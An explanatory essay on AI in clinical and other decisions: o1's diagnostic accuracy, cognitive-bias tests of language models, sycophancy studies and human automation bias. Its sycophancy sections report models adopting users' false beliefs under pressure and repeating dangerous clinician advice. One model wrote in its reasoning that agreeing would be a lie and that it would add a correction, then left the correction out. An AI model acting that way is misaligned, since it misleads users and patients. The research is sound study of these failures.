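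One of the most careful studies so far is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, published in Science in 2026. They used the records of 76 patients admitted to a Boston hospital through its emergency department. OpenAI's model o1 and two experienced specialists in internal medicine read the same text from each patient's record and each listed up to five possible diagnoses, based on the information available at three stages. The first stage was triage, when a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor.

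Two other doctors then scored the lists without being told who had written them, and both said they couldn't tell for the great majority. The table gives the share of cases in which a list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
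| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the percentages correspond to 51 of the 76 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the doctors. The model's lead was largest at this stage, when the least information was available. By admission, it was only two patients ahead of the better doctor. With so few patients, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way.

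The doctors in this comparison were at a disadvantage because, unlike in a hospital, they never saw the patients. They had to work from notes, the form of information that suits a language model best. They also weren't emergency specialists. From the second stage on, the notes included the emergency doctor's own reasoning, so o1 was partly building on a human diagnosis.

A list of five diagnoses also gets full credit if one is right, however alarming or far-fetched the other four are. A doctor who took every suggestion seriously would order many unnecessary tests. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted, so the study can't show how often o1 would raise a false alarm about someone who should go home. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs treatment now and who can leave.

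Some missed diagnoses are much worse than others, as the threshold model shows. In a separate test on written cases, an earlier version of the AI model, o1-preview, typically listed 92 per cent of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than experienced doctors listed. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, however, o1-preview scored 89 per cent, against 34 per cent for doctors using their usual reference works.

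In the same study, 553 clinicians estimated the probability of disease in five written cases, and their answers were much noisier than those of o1-preview, which answered each case 100 times. So a language model can be much more consistent than a group of doctors, though not perfectly consistent. This comparison doesn't show whether the model shares the doctors' psychological biases.

The paper first appeared as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). The published version wisely dropped "superhuman" from the title. Adam Rodman, one of its senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are very good at integrating information a doctor has already gathered and selected, but not at the rest of diagnosis, such as examining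 the patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or phoning round for missing facts. Dawes divided the work between people and equations in almost the same way in 1979.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it with stronger models, so the figures probably understate what current systems can do with the same notes. The other limits still apply to newer models. To learn whether patients benefit, researchers need prospective trials, which plan the comparison in advance and then track patients' outcomes. Brodeur and colleagues call for such trials, and Rodman says that good diagnoses on old records don't mean that "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care".

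Forecasting world events gives a cleaner comparison in one respect, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. A model can't have learned them in training, and the forecasts can later be checked against what happened. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its running contest between people and language models. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). The models had been improving steadily, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

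## Do AI systems have biases of their own, and do they pick up the user's?

A language model can be accurate on average and still change its answer because the prompt mentions an irrelevant number, or because the doctor using it has already named the wrong disease. Average accuracy doesn't reveal these weaknesses, so researchers look for them with experiments much like the ones psychologists run on people.

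### Testing a model for bias

The usual test for bias compares a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapted Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment for six small language models. Both prompts ask what percentage of United Nations members are African countries, but the wheel lands on 10 in one and on 65 in the other. If the model guesses higher after 65, the number must be the cause.

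Famous experiments are poor tests of a model because its training data may describe them. For this reason, Valencia-Clavijo left the question about African countries out of the main results and used variants, such as questions about Asian or French-speaking countries. The models' guesses still mostly moved towards the number.

This method works better on models than on people in one respect. Someone who has seen one wording of the disease problem will remember it when given the other. A model normally starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can give the same model both versions as often as they like.

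Biases could enter a model at two stages. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly written by people. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that human biases affect which words occur together, and that a model learns these patterns. Developers then tune the model to give helpful answers, which can remove biases or add them. Hagendorff and colleagues found that some intuitive errors of earlier GPT models were weaker or absent in ChatGPT, while Itzhak and colleagues found that tuning introduced new biases.

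### How biased are the models?

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest surveys, *The Bias is in the Details*. They worked with psychologists to write 220 decision scenarios to test for eight biases, turned them into 27,500 prompts and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. On average, the models gave the biased answer in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases. Larger models tended to give fewer biased answers. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer to about 74 per cent of the framing questions, compared with 18 per cent for its larger successor, Phi-4. More detailed prompts reduced most biases, by up to 14.9 per cent, but made models more likely to blame a person's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain.

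These percentages depend on which answers the researchers counted as biased, and some of those choices are debatable. In one example, the model chooses between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so the researchers counted taking the 100 as biased, although a cautious person could prefer it without making a mistake. In another, the model has to say which of two people is a therapist and which an electrician, when one wears overalls and the other a shirt and dress pants. Picking the smartly dressed person as the therapist counts as biased, but electricians surely wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence of who does which job.

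Paired prompts avoid much of this difficulty because researchers need only assume that both versions should get the same answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used 30 pairs of business decisions, five for each of six biases, taken from the 30,000 tests built for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). Seven models from four developers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave 12,350 answers.

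Kraishan's score is the average shift in the model's answers between the two versions, as a share of the answer scale, so 0.1 is one step on an 11-option scale. A positive score means the model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's do.

| Bias | Average score | Statistically reliable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than gains) | −0.59 | No |
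| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | No |
| Escalation (investing more in a failing plan because of past investment) | −0.07 | No |
| Availability | −0.04 | No |

All seven models anchored as people do, but framing shifted their answers in the opposite direction from people's, and by a larger amount. An auditor who checked only for the human framing bias would miss that wording still changes the models' answers. Kraishan suspects that developers have trained models so hard to sound rational that the models now overcorrect, but the experiment can't test this. The negative score for loss aversion may not be a fault, since a decision maker who simply maximised the average payoff would also produce it.

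With only five cases per bias, a few unusual ones could have a large effect on a score. Results varied so much across the five loss-aversion cases that even their score, the largest in the table, could be due to chance.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Kraishan found no sign that longer reasoning reduces anchoring and framing in AI models, although many psychologists attribute these biases to quick, intuitive thinking. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were no less biased than the ordinary versions in any of the four model families, and no model's bias reliably fell as it reasoned for longer.

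Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They had pairs of models negotiate the prices of 161 items from online classified adverts, and in some negotiations told the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored each deal for the buyer, with 1 for reaching its target price and 0 for paying the most it should accept. The table shows how much a high opening price lowered the buyer's score.

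| Buyer | Not told of the seller's tactic | Told of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning model based on Qwen2.5) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

In one negotiation, the buyer hoped to rent an apartment for $1,530 and the seller wanted $2,550. A drop of 0.38 in that negotiation would mean the buyer paid about $270 more.

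QwQ anchored less than Qwen2.5 with or without the warning. But o1 anchored as much as GPT-4o until the prompt warned of the seller's tactic, so the results for o1 only partly conflict with Kraishan's. Reasoning may help mainly when the prompt identifies what to guard against. Kraishan also told models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering, without warning them that any of the numbers might be misleading. This lowered the anchoring score by only 0.015, about a tenth, which could have been due to chance.

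The tasks also differ. An opening price gives the buyer information about what the seller might accept, and resisting it takes bargaining skill as well as clear thinking. Both reasoning models got better prices than their non-reasoning counterparts even when the seller wasn't told to open high. QwQ was also trained differently from Qwen2.5, so longer reasoning isn't the only possible explanation for its advantage. Kraishan made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in GPT-5.1.

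However, Kraishan's models didn't always reason for long. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words) regardless of its limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 with a limit of 8,192. By contrast, Takenami and colleagues ran o1 at its highest reasoning setting. We therefore can't rule out that much longer reasoning would reduce anchoring.

### Moral advice and the order of options

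Models can also have biases that people lack. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing over acting. In a second study with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whichever option "no" stood for.

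Suppose a family asks whether to keep a relative on a ventilator, and a model that tends to answer no says no. If the family had asked whether to switch the ventilator off, the same tendency would have led to the opposite advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models still showed both biases in more natural situations.

The "no" bias is plainly a fault, because the two answers contradict each other. Omission bias is harder to judge, since many people believe that killing is worse than letting die. Dentella and colleagues make a similar point about a self-driving car that must either hit three pedestrians or turn and hit one. Developers make a moral choice whether they train away the car's reluctance to turn or leave it in.

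Even trivial changes to a question's format can affect a model's moral answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models responded differently when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that such effects invalidate earlier conclusions about models' moral views. This is also a reason to be cautious about any bias test that uses a single format.

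The order of options also affects AI models' answers. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that between 30 and 66 per cent of choices in one set of comparisons depended on which option came first. On opinion questions, the three models tested picked the first option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent expected by chance. Adding a general warning against bias to the prompt made the models much less likely to favour the first option on opinion questions, but slightly worse on judgement tasks such as anchoring. Asking twice with the order reversed is a simple way to catch this bias.

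Many of these models are now old. Cheung and colleagues mostly tested systems from 2024 or earlier, as did Huang and colleagues, and the newest in the survey by Knipper and colleagues date from the first half of 2025. Kraishan tested more recent models, but none of these studies covers Anthropic's current Claude Opus 5.5. Kraishan also notes that Malberg and colleagues gave older models tests from the same collection and found biases in the same direction as people's. The two studies used different methods, but the direction of a bias may well change between model generations, so hospitals and courts would need to repeat such tests whenever they change models.

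### Sycophancy and where it comes from

All the tests so far leave out the user's opinion. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It is most dangerous in an adviser that is supposed to catch the user's mistakes.

The usual explanation for why AI systems agree with their users is that they are trained on human approval. Late in training, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and tune the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them over a correct one that doesn't, so this tuning can reward agreement.

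Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They measured sycophancy after training on general text, after training on example answers, and after tuning on preferences. Before preference tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. The tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model, SmolLM3, sided with the user's opinion 71 per cent of the time after the general text, 92 per cent after the example answers, and still 92 per cent after preference tuning.

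Human approval may still matter more than these figures suggest. If developers take their example answers from chatbots already shaped by people's preferences, human approval still influences the new models through those examples. Large commercial models may also respond differently to the same kind of tuning. But the results suggest that developers can't fix sycophancy just by changing how they collect ratings, because the finished models still abandoned correct answers to mathematical and medical questions 43 to 68 per cent of the time when a user pushed back.

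### How models respond to pressure

The newest commercial models also give in when a user keeps arguing. In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had a language model play a user who firmly believes something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The simulated user argued with the model being tested for up to 25 turns, adapting each argument to the model's last reply. The table shows how often models came to assert the false belief, for 100 factual errors and 100 stereotypes.

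| Model | Factual errors: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for factual errors include a few cases (2 to 8 per cent) in which the model didn't know the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the replies, including its own, although a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 88 per cent of its verdicts. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures, though still high, are probably a better guide to ordinary use. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position in 44 per cent of the turns that used them.

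Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of some models. In 50 to 89 per cent of the turns they analysed in which these models gave in to the user, the reasoning still contained the correct answer. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it planned to add a correction, but its reply didn't include one. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. That may go too far, since written reasoning is an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer. But the finding does suggest that more medical knowledge alone would not stop a model from giving in.

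A model can look much better on a different measure. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's own audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. But the audit defines sycophancy as unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or apology, so a model could avoid all of these and still give in to a doctor who insists.

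Appeals to authority can also make models more likely to give harmful answers. *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* reports more than 10 million runs in which 20 models faced clinical dilemmas, some with pressure modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The models gave potentially harmful answers in 11.7 per cent of all runs, and the share was highest when the prompt invoked authority or said that someone else would take responsibility. Most of the harmful answers didn't depend on pressure, however. Without a safety reminder, the share was 14 to 16 per cent when there was no pressure and 16.6 per cent across all conditions. A short instruction to verify the decision, or to refer it to someone else if it seemed unsafe, reduced the share to 10.1 per cent.

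### When the clinician is wrong

Doctors can influence a model just by mentioning what they think. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran each case 20 times with 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

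Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps on its own. It was then given the case again with a clinician's notes and instructions to do its own analysis. Some notes came from an expert and included the right diagnosis. Others left it out and recommended steps, some of them dangerous, that an inexperienced doctor might take.

With the expert's notes, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Part of that gain probably came from copying, since the answer was on the expert's list. The misleading notes lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, but by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro.

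The models also repeated dangerous advice. Doctors had rated how much harm each misleading step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11 per cent. Someone reading one of these recommendations might mistake it for an independent second opinion in favour of the step.

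Some of this repetition was random. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the steps that a model gave in more than half of its runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent. The filter kept 73 per cent of the expert's helpful steps. But Llama 3.3 still repeated a third of the potentially fatal steps with the filter, down from 78 per cent without it.

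Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician argue with the model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o accepted the clinician's view in 100 per cent of cases when the clinician was right and in 97 per cent when the clinician was wrong. GPT-5 with reasoning switched on accepted only about 26 per cent of correct arguments and 6 per cent of wrong ones.

Suppose a doctor and an AI model are each right in 80 of 100 cases, and their errors are unrelated. In 16 cases only the doctor is right, and in another 16 only the model is. The doctor argues for her own diagnosis whenever they disagree.

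If the model gives way as often as GPT-4o did, it drops its objection in all 16 cases where she is right and in about 15.5 of the 16 where she is wrong. She is right in only 51 per cent of the cases where it gives way, so its agreement is almost no evidence for her view. A model like GPT-5 with reasoning keeps about 15 of its 16 correct objections, and when it does give way, she is right about 81 per cent of the time. But it also keeps about 12 of its 16 wrong objections, so she still has to work out which ones to believe.

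A doctor who treats an easily won argument as confirmation will become too confident. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made users more overconfident and more extreme in their attitudes. They cite other experiments in which such chatbots made people more dependent and misled novices trying to solve problems.

### Advice that can correct the user

An adviser can correct a user's error only if it doesn't make the same one. The bias tests give mixed results on whether models share users' errors. Models anchor in the same direction as people, so a judge and an AI who both read a prosecutor's demand for nine months may both drift towards it. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that nine months is right. With framing, a recent model may err in the opposite direction from the user. The two would then at least disagree, though the model's answer could be just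 as wrong.

Models don't seem to pick up a particular bias from the way a user reasons. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, put a biased message from a user before the test question and measured nine biases in eight models of the GPT-4o generation. Six of the models became more biased than when they saw the question alone, but a neutral message had a similar and often larger effect. A message that showed anchoring, for example, was no more likely to increase anchoring than to increase any other bias. Models picked up the diagnoses and next steps in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues much more directly. A user's conclusions therefore seem to be a greater danger than the reasoning behind them.

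The wording of the question therefore matters. Asking "What could explain these symptoms?" instead of "Could this be pneumonia?" avoids giving the model a diagnosis to agree with. For models that agree too readily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's own list of diagnoses before telling it what the clinician thinks. In their tests, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident also helped. The models then listed the right diagnosis about as often as when they worked alone, and they kept the benefit of the expert's notes. The statement didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

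Even if a doctor leaves her opinion out of the question, the patient's file may already contain it, as some of the notes did in the study of o1 by Brodeur and colleagues. A hospital that wants an independent opinion would have to give the AI the symptoms and test results without the working diagnosis. The doctor can add her view afterwards, since an expert's input often improves the answer. If the model's answer then changes, she can compare it with the first.

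## When do people accept AI advice they should reject?

People often accept machine errors they could have caught. Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to a commission error, which is following a wrong output. For example, a radiologist might order a biopsy because a program marked a harmless shadow as a tumour. It can also lead to an omission error, which is missing something because the system didn't flag it. If the program marks nothing and the radiologist stops looking, she may miss a real tumour.

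Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which people accept an AI's advice instead of checking it. A doctor who carefully checks an AI's wrong diagnosis and still accepts it has over-relied on the AI, but not through automation bias. Most experiments record only what people decided, so they show over-reliance more clearly than its cause.

### Cockpits and missile batteries

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching several gauges. Some had an automated aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and recommended what to do. The gauges were always right, but the aid, though very reliable, was not perfect.

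In a simulated flight task, an automated aid recommended the wrong action six times, and students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges contradicted it. The aid also failed to announce six events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of these events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. The students were not flying real aircraft, but Mosier and colleagues had already found similar errors among airline pilots in a simulator.

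In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to a task that a machine seems to handle well. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the habit gets stronger. When the machine fails, the person may not look at the information that would reveal the failure. In some of Manzey's experiments, people did look at it and followed the wrong advice anyway, apparently without taking in what they saw. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, and that practice and instructions don't prevent them.

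On this account, automation bias is a side effect of sensibly relying on an aid to save effort. The aid would save none if people still had to check everything as thoroughly as they would without it.

Checking can also be nearly impossible in the time available. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

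A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad and that its crews had learned to react quickly and trust it. But the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery had poor contact with other units. Unlike Skitka's students, who could look at a reliable gauge, the Patriot crew had little to check the classification against, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. The incident shows the danger of trusting automation, but it would be unfair to blame it all on the crew's automation bias.

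### Wrong advice in medicine

Hospitals usually expect a doctor to catch an AI's mistakes. AHRQ, the US government agency that researches health care quality, warns that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

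| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The images in front of them gave them what they needed to reject those suggestions.

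Chatbots can mislead doctors in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The recommendations were correct for one group and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other.

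Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent for physicians given correct recommendations and 73.3 per cent for those given the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

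Each error probably lowered scores by more than 14 points. If scores on the three cases without errors were unaffected, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was presumably larger among those who read the bad advice. We can't tell from the trial whether the training helped, because every participant received it.

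Hudes's 2026 preprint *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, which had not been peer-reviewed, reports an even larger effect for advice designed to do harm. In the study, 225 physicians received written cases from neurocritical care (intensive care for patients with serious brain conditions). They made a harmful decision 49.4 per cent of the time when the AI's advice steered them towards one, compared with 2.0 per cent when it didn't. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. Deliberate manipulation is probably harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, so we shouldn't use the 49.4 per cent figure to predict how often everyday AI errors will harm patients.

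### Compared with what?

All three experiments compare wrong advice with right advice. Suppose doctors score 75 per cent alone, 85 with right advice and 65 with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their score by 10 points compared with working alone, and the other 10 points of the gap between right and wrong advice are the benefit of right advice. To separate the two effects, researchers need to measure how doctors do without advice.

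*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 inexperienced medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate than no explanation did, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement.

Students can also become more accurate overall while some become less accurate. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they seemed to notice its influence without reliably knowing whether it was good or bad. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the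 case a second time, since no comparison group did so without AI.

Doctors' unaided decisions may also be a low standard for comparison. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians decided how to support patients' circulation in complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each clinician handled one case without AI advice. A panel of five experts had scored every possible decision beforehand, and by those scores the unaided decisions varied greatly in quality and were often poor.

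Whether AI advice helps therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is right. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. With an AI that is right in a share *a* of cases, they would score 79.7*a* + 19.8(1 − *a*) per cent overall. If they would have scored 70 per cent alone, the AI would improve their score only if it was right in more than about 84 per cent of cases. Its suggestions were right for only 70 per cent of the 40 mammograms after the credibility phase.

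### When the outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice an AI's mistakes when they can see how their patients do. The study had 223 participants who reported working as doctors, and each treated 60 imaginary patients with a rare disease. An AI had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

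The AI's labels were useless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent recovered either way. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues treated the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

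| Drug | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Doctors' rating | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' choices helped to hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled "highly sensitive" and about 17 of the 30 others. At the drug's true recovery rates, we would expect about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. The label appeared to be right only because the doctors had followed it and treated more of the first group. To detect the mistake, they had to compare only the treated patients in each group, and about 70 per cent of those recovered in both.

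With the useless drug, the two groups recovered equally often, but the doctors saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients and only about 8 others recover after treatment. They also left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little chance to discover that patients recovered just as well without the drug.

Keeping some faith in the labels was more reasonable than it sounds, though. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could easily produce a 20-point difference between their recovery rates. A doctor with good reason to trust the AI could therefore see this evidence and still think the groups differed by about 18 points, the gap between the average ratings. Rating a useless drug at 68 out of 100 is much harder to excuse, but people can make that mistake without an AI, by crediting a treatment with recoveries that would have happened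 anyway.

Doctors who thought the AI was more reliable did not follow its labels noticeably more often, so a questionnaire about trust may not predict reliance well. The task was very artificial, though. In practice, doctors know more about a patient than a label and usually have more than two options.

### Would a colleague mislead them just as much?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that wrong advice from a colleague misleads doctors in the same way. If they are right, these experiments show how people respond to advice in general, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for the result. The trial by Qazi and colleagues can't test this objection, because its control group received correct advice from the same AI and no participant received wrong advice from a person.

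A better experiment would give doctors identical advice and randomly attribute it to an AI or a colleague. Under each label, some of the advice would be right and some wrong, and a control group would get no advice. Suppose doctors score 85 with right advice and 60 with wrong advice when they think it comes from an AI, and 84 and 63 when they think it comes from a colleague. The gap is 25 points for the AI and 21 for the colleague, so only 4 of the 25 points come from believing the advice came from an AI.

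In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) used a similar method to compare AI with an ordinary medical test. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after seeing a result. They presented the result to some physicians as an AI prediction and to others as a common dipstick test with the same accuracy. Replacing the dipstick with a colleague's opinion would test the objection.

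In 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with advice that human experts had written, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse regardless of the label. The radiologists among them rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, a sign of algorithm aversion, but wrong advice still misled them. In their paper on the experiment, *Do as AI say*, the researchers caution that they used only eight cases and a web-based tool, and that many participants were fairly inexperienced.

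The earlier version of the drug experiment also supports the objection. Vinas and colleagues report the same pattern of over-treatment and mistaken ratings there, even though the participants were ordinary internet users and the researchers didn't describe the patient labels as coming from an AI.

The objection is probably right that much of the effect would also occur with a colleague's mistaken advice, but that leaves the patient no better off. An AI also has more chances to mislead, because it can comment on every case, while a doctor may ask a colleague about only a few difficult ones a week.

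### Workload, rare errors and fluent text

If automation bias comes from dividing attention, it should grow when people are busy. Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 by having people perform several tasks in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of its failures, compared with about 82 per cent for those whose system alternated between higher and lower reliability. When people had only the engines to watch, they caught nearly all the failures.

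There is less direct evidence about busy doctors. The registration of Qazi and colleagues' trial, in Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, lists fatigue during long shifts and pressure to be efficient among the suspected causes of automation bias. The trial didn't vary either, so it can't show how much they matter.

Checking is less rewarding when errors are rare. Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes to check an AI's reading and always spots a mistake if she checks. If the AI is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, as in the later part of Dratsch's study, she finds an error for every 17 minutes of checking. If it is wrong in one case in 200, she finds one for every 17 hours, and she might well stop looking carefully.

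Rare things are also easier to miss when people do look. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed about 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. The medical experiments put errors in 30 to 50 per cent of the relevant cases, so they probably exaggerate how often doctors will get bad advice from a good AI. But they may underestimate how often doctors will miss the errors that do occur.

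A bad first experience with AI advice may not make people more careful. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study in which changing the order of right and wrong suggestions did not affect how readily physicians accepted later ones.

Fluent writing may also make readers less critical, because people often take confident, well-organised text as a sign of knowledge. NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". Shruthi Shekar and colleagues found that people with no medical training rated inaccurate medical answers from GPT-3, an early language model, about as highly as doctors' answers. Four physicians had first sorted the model's answers by accuracy, according to PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice*. But the AI's answers and the doctors' differed in more than fluency, so the experiment doesn't show that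 fluency caused the trust.

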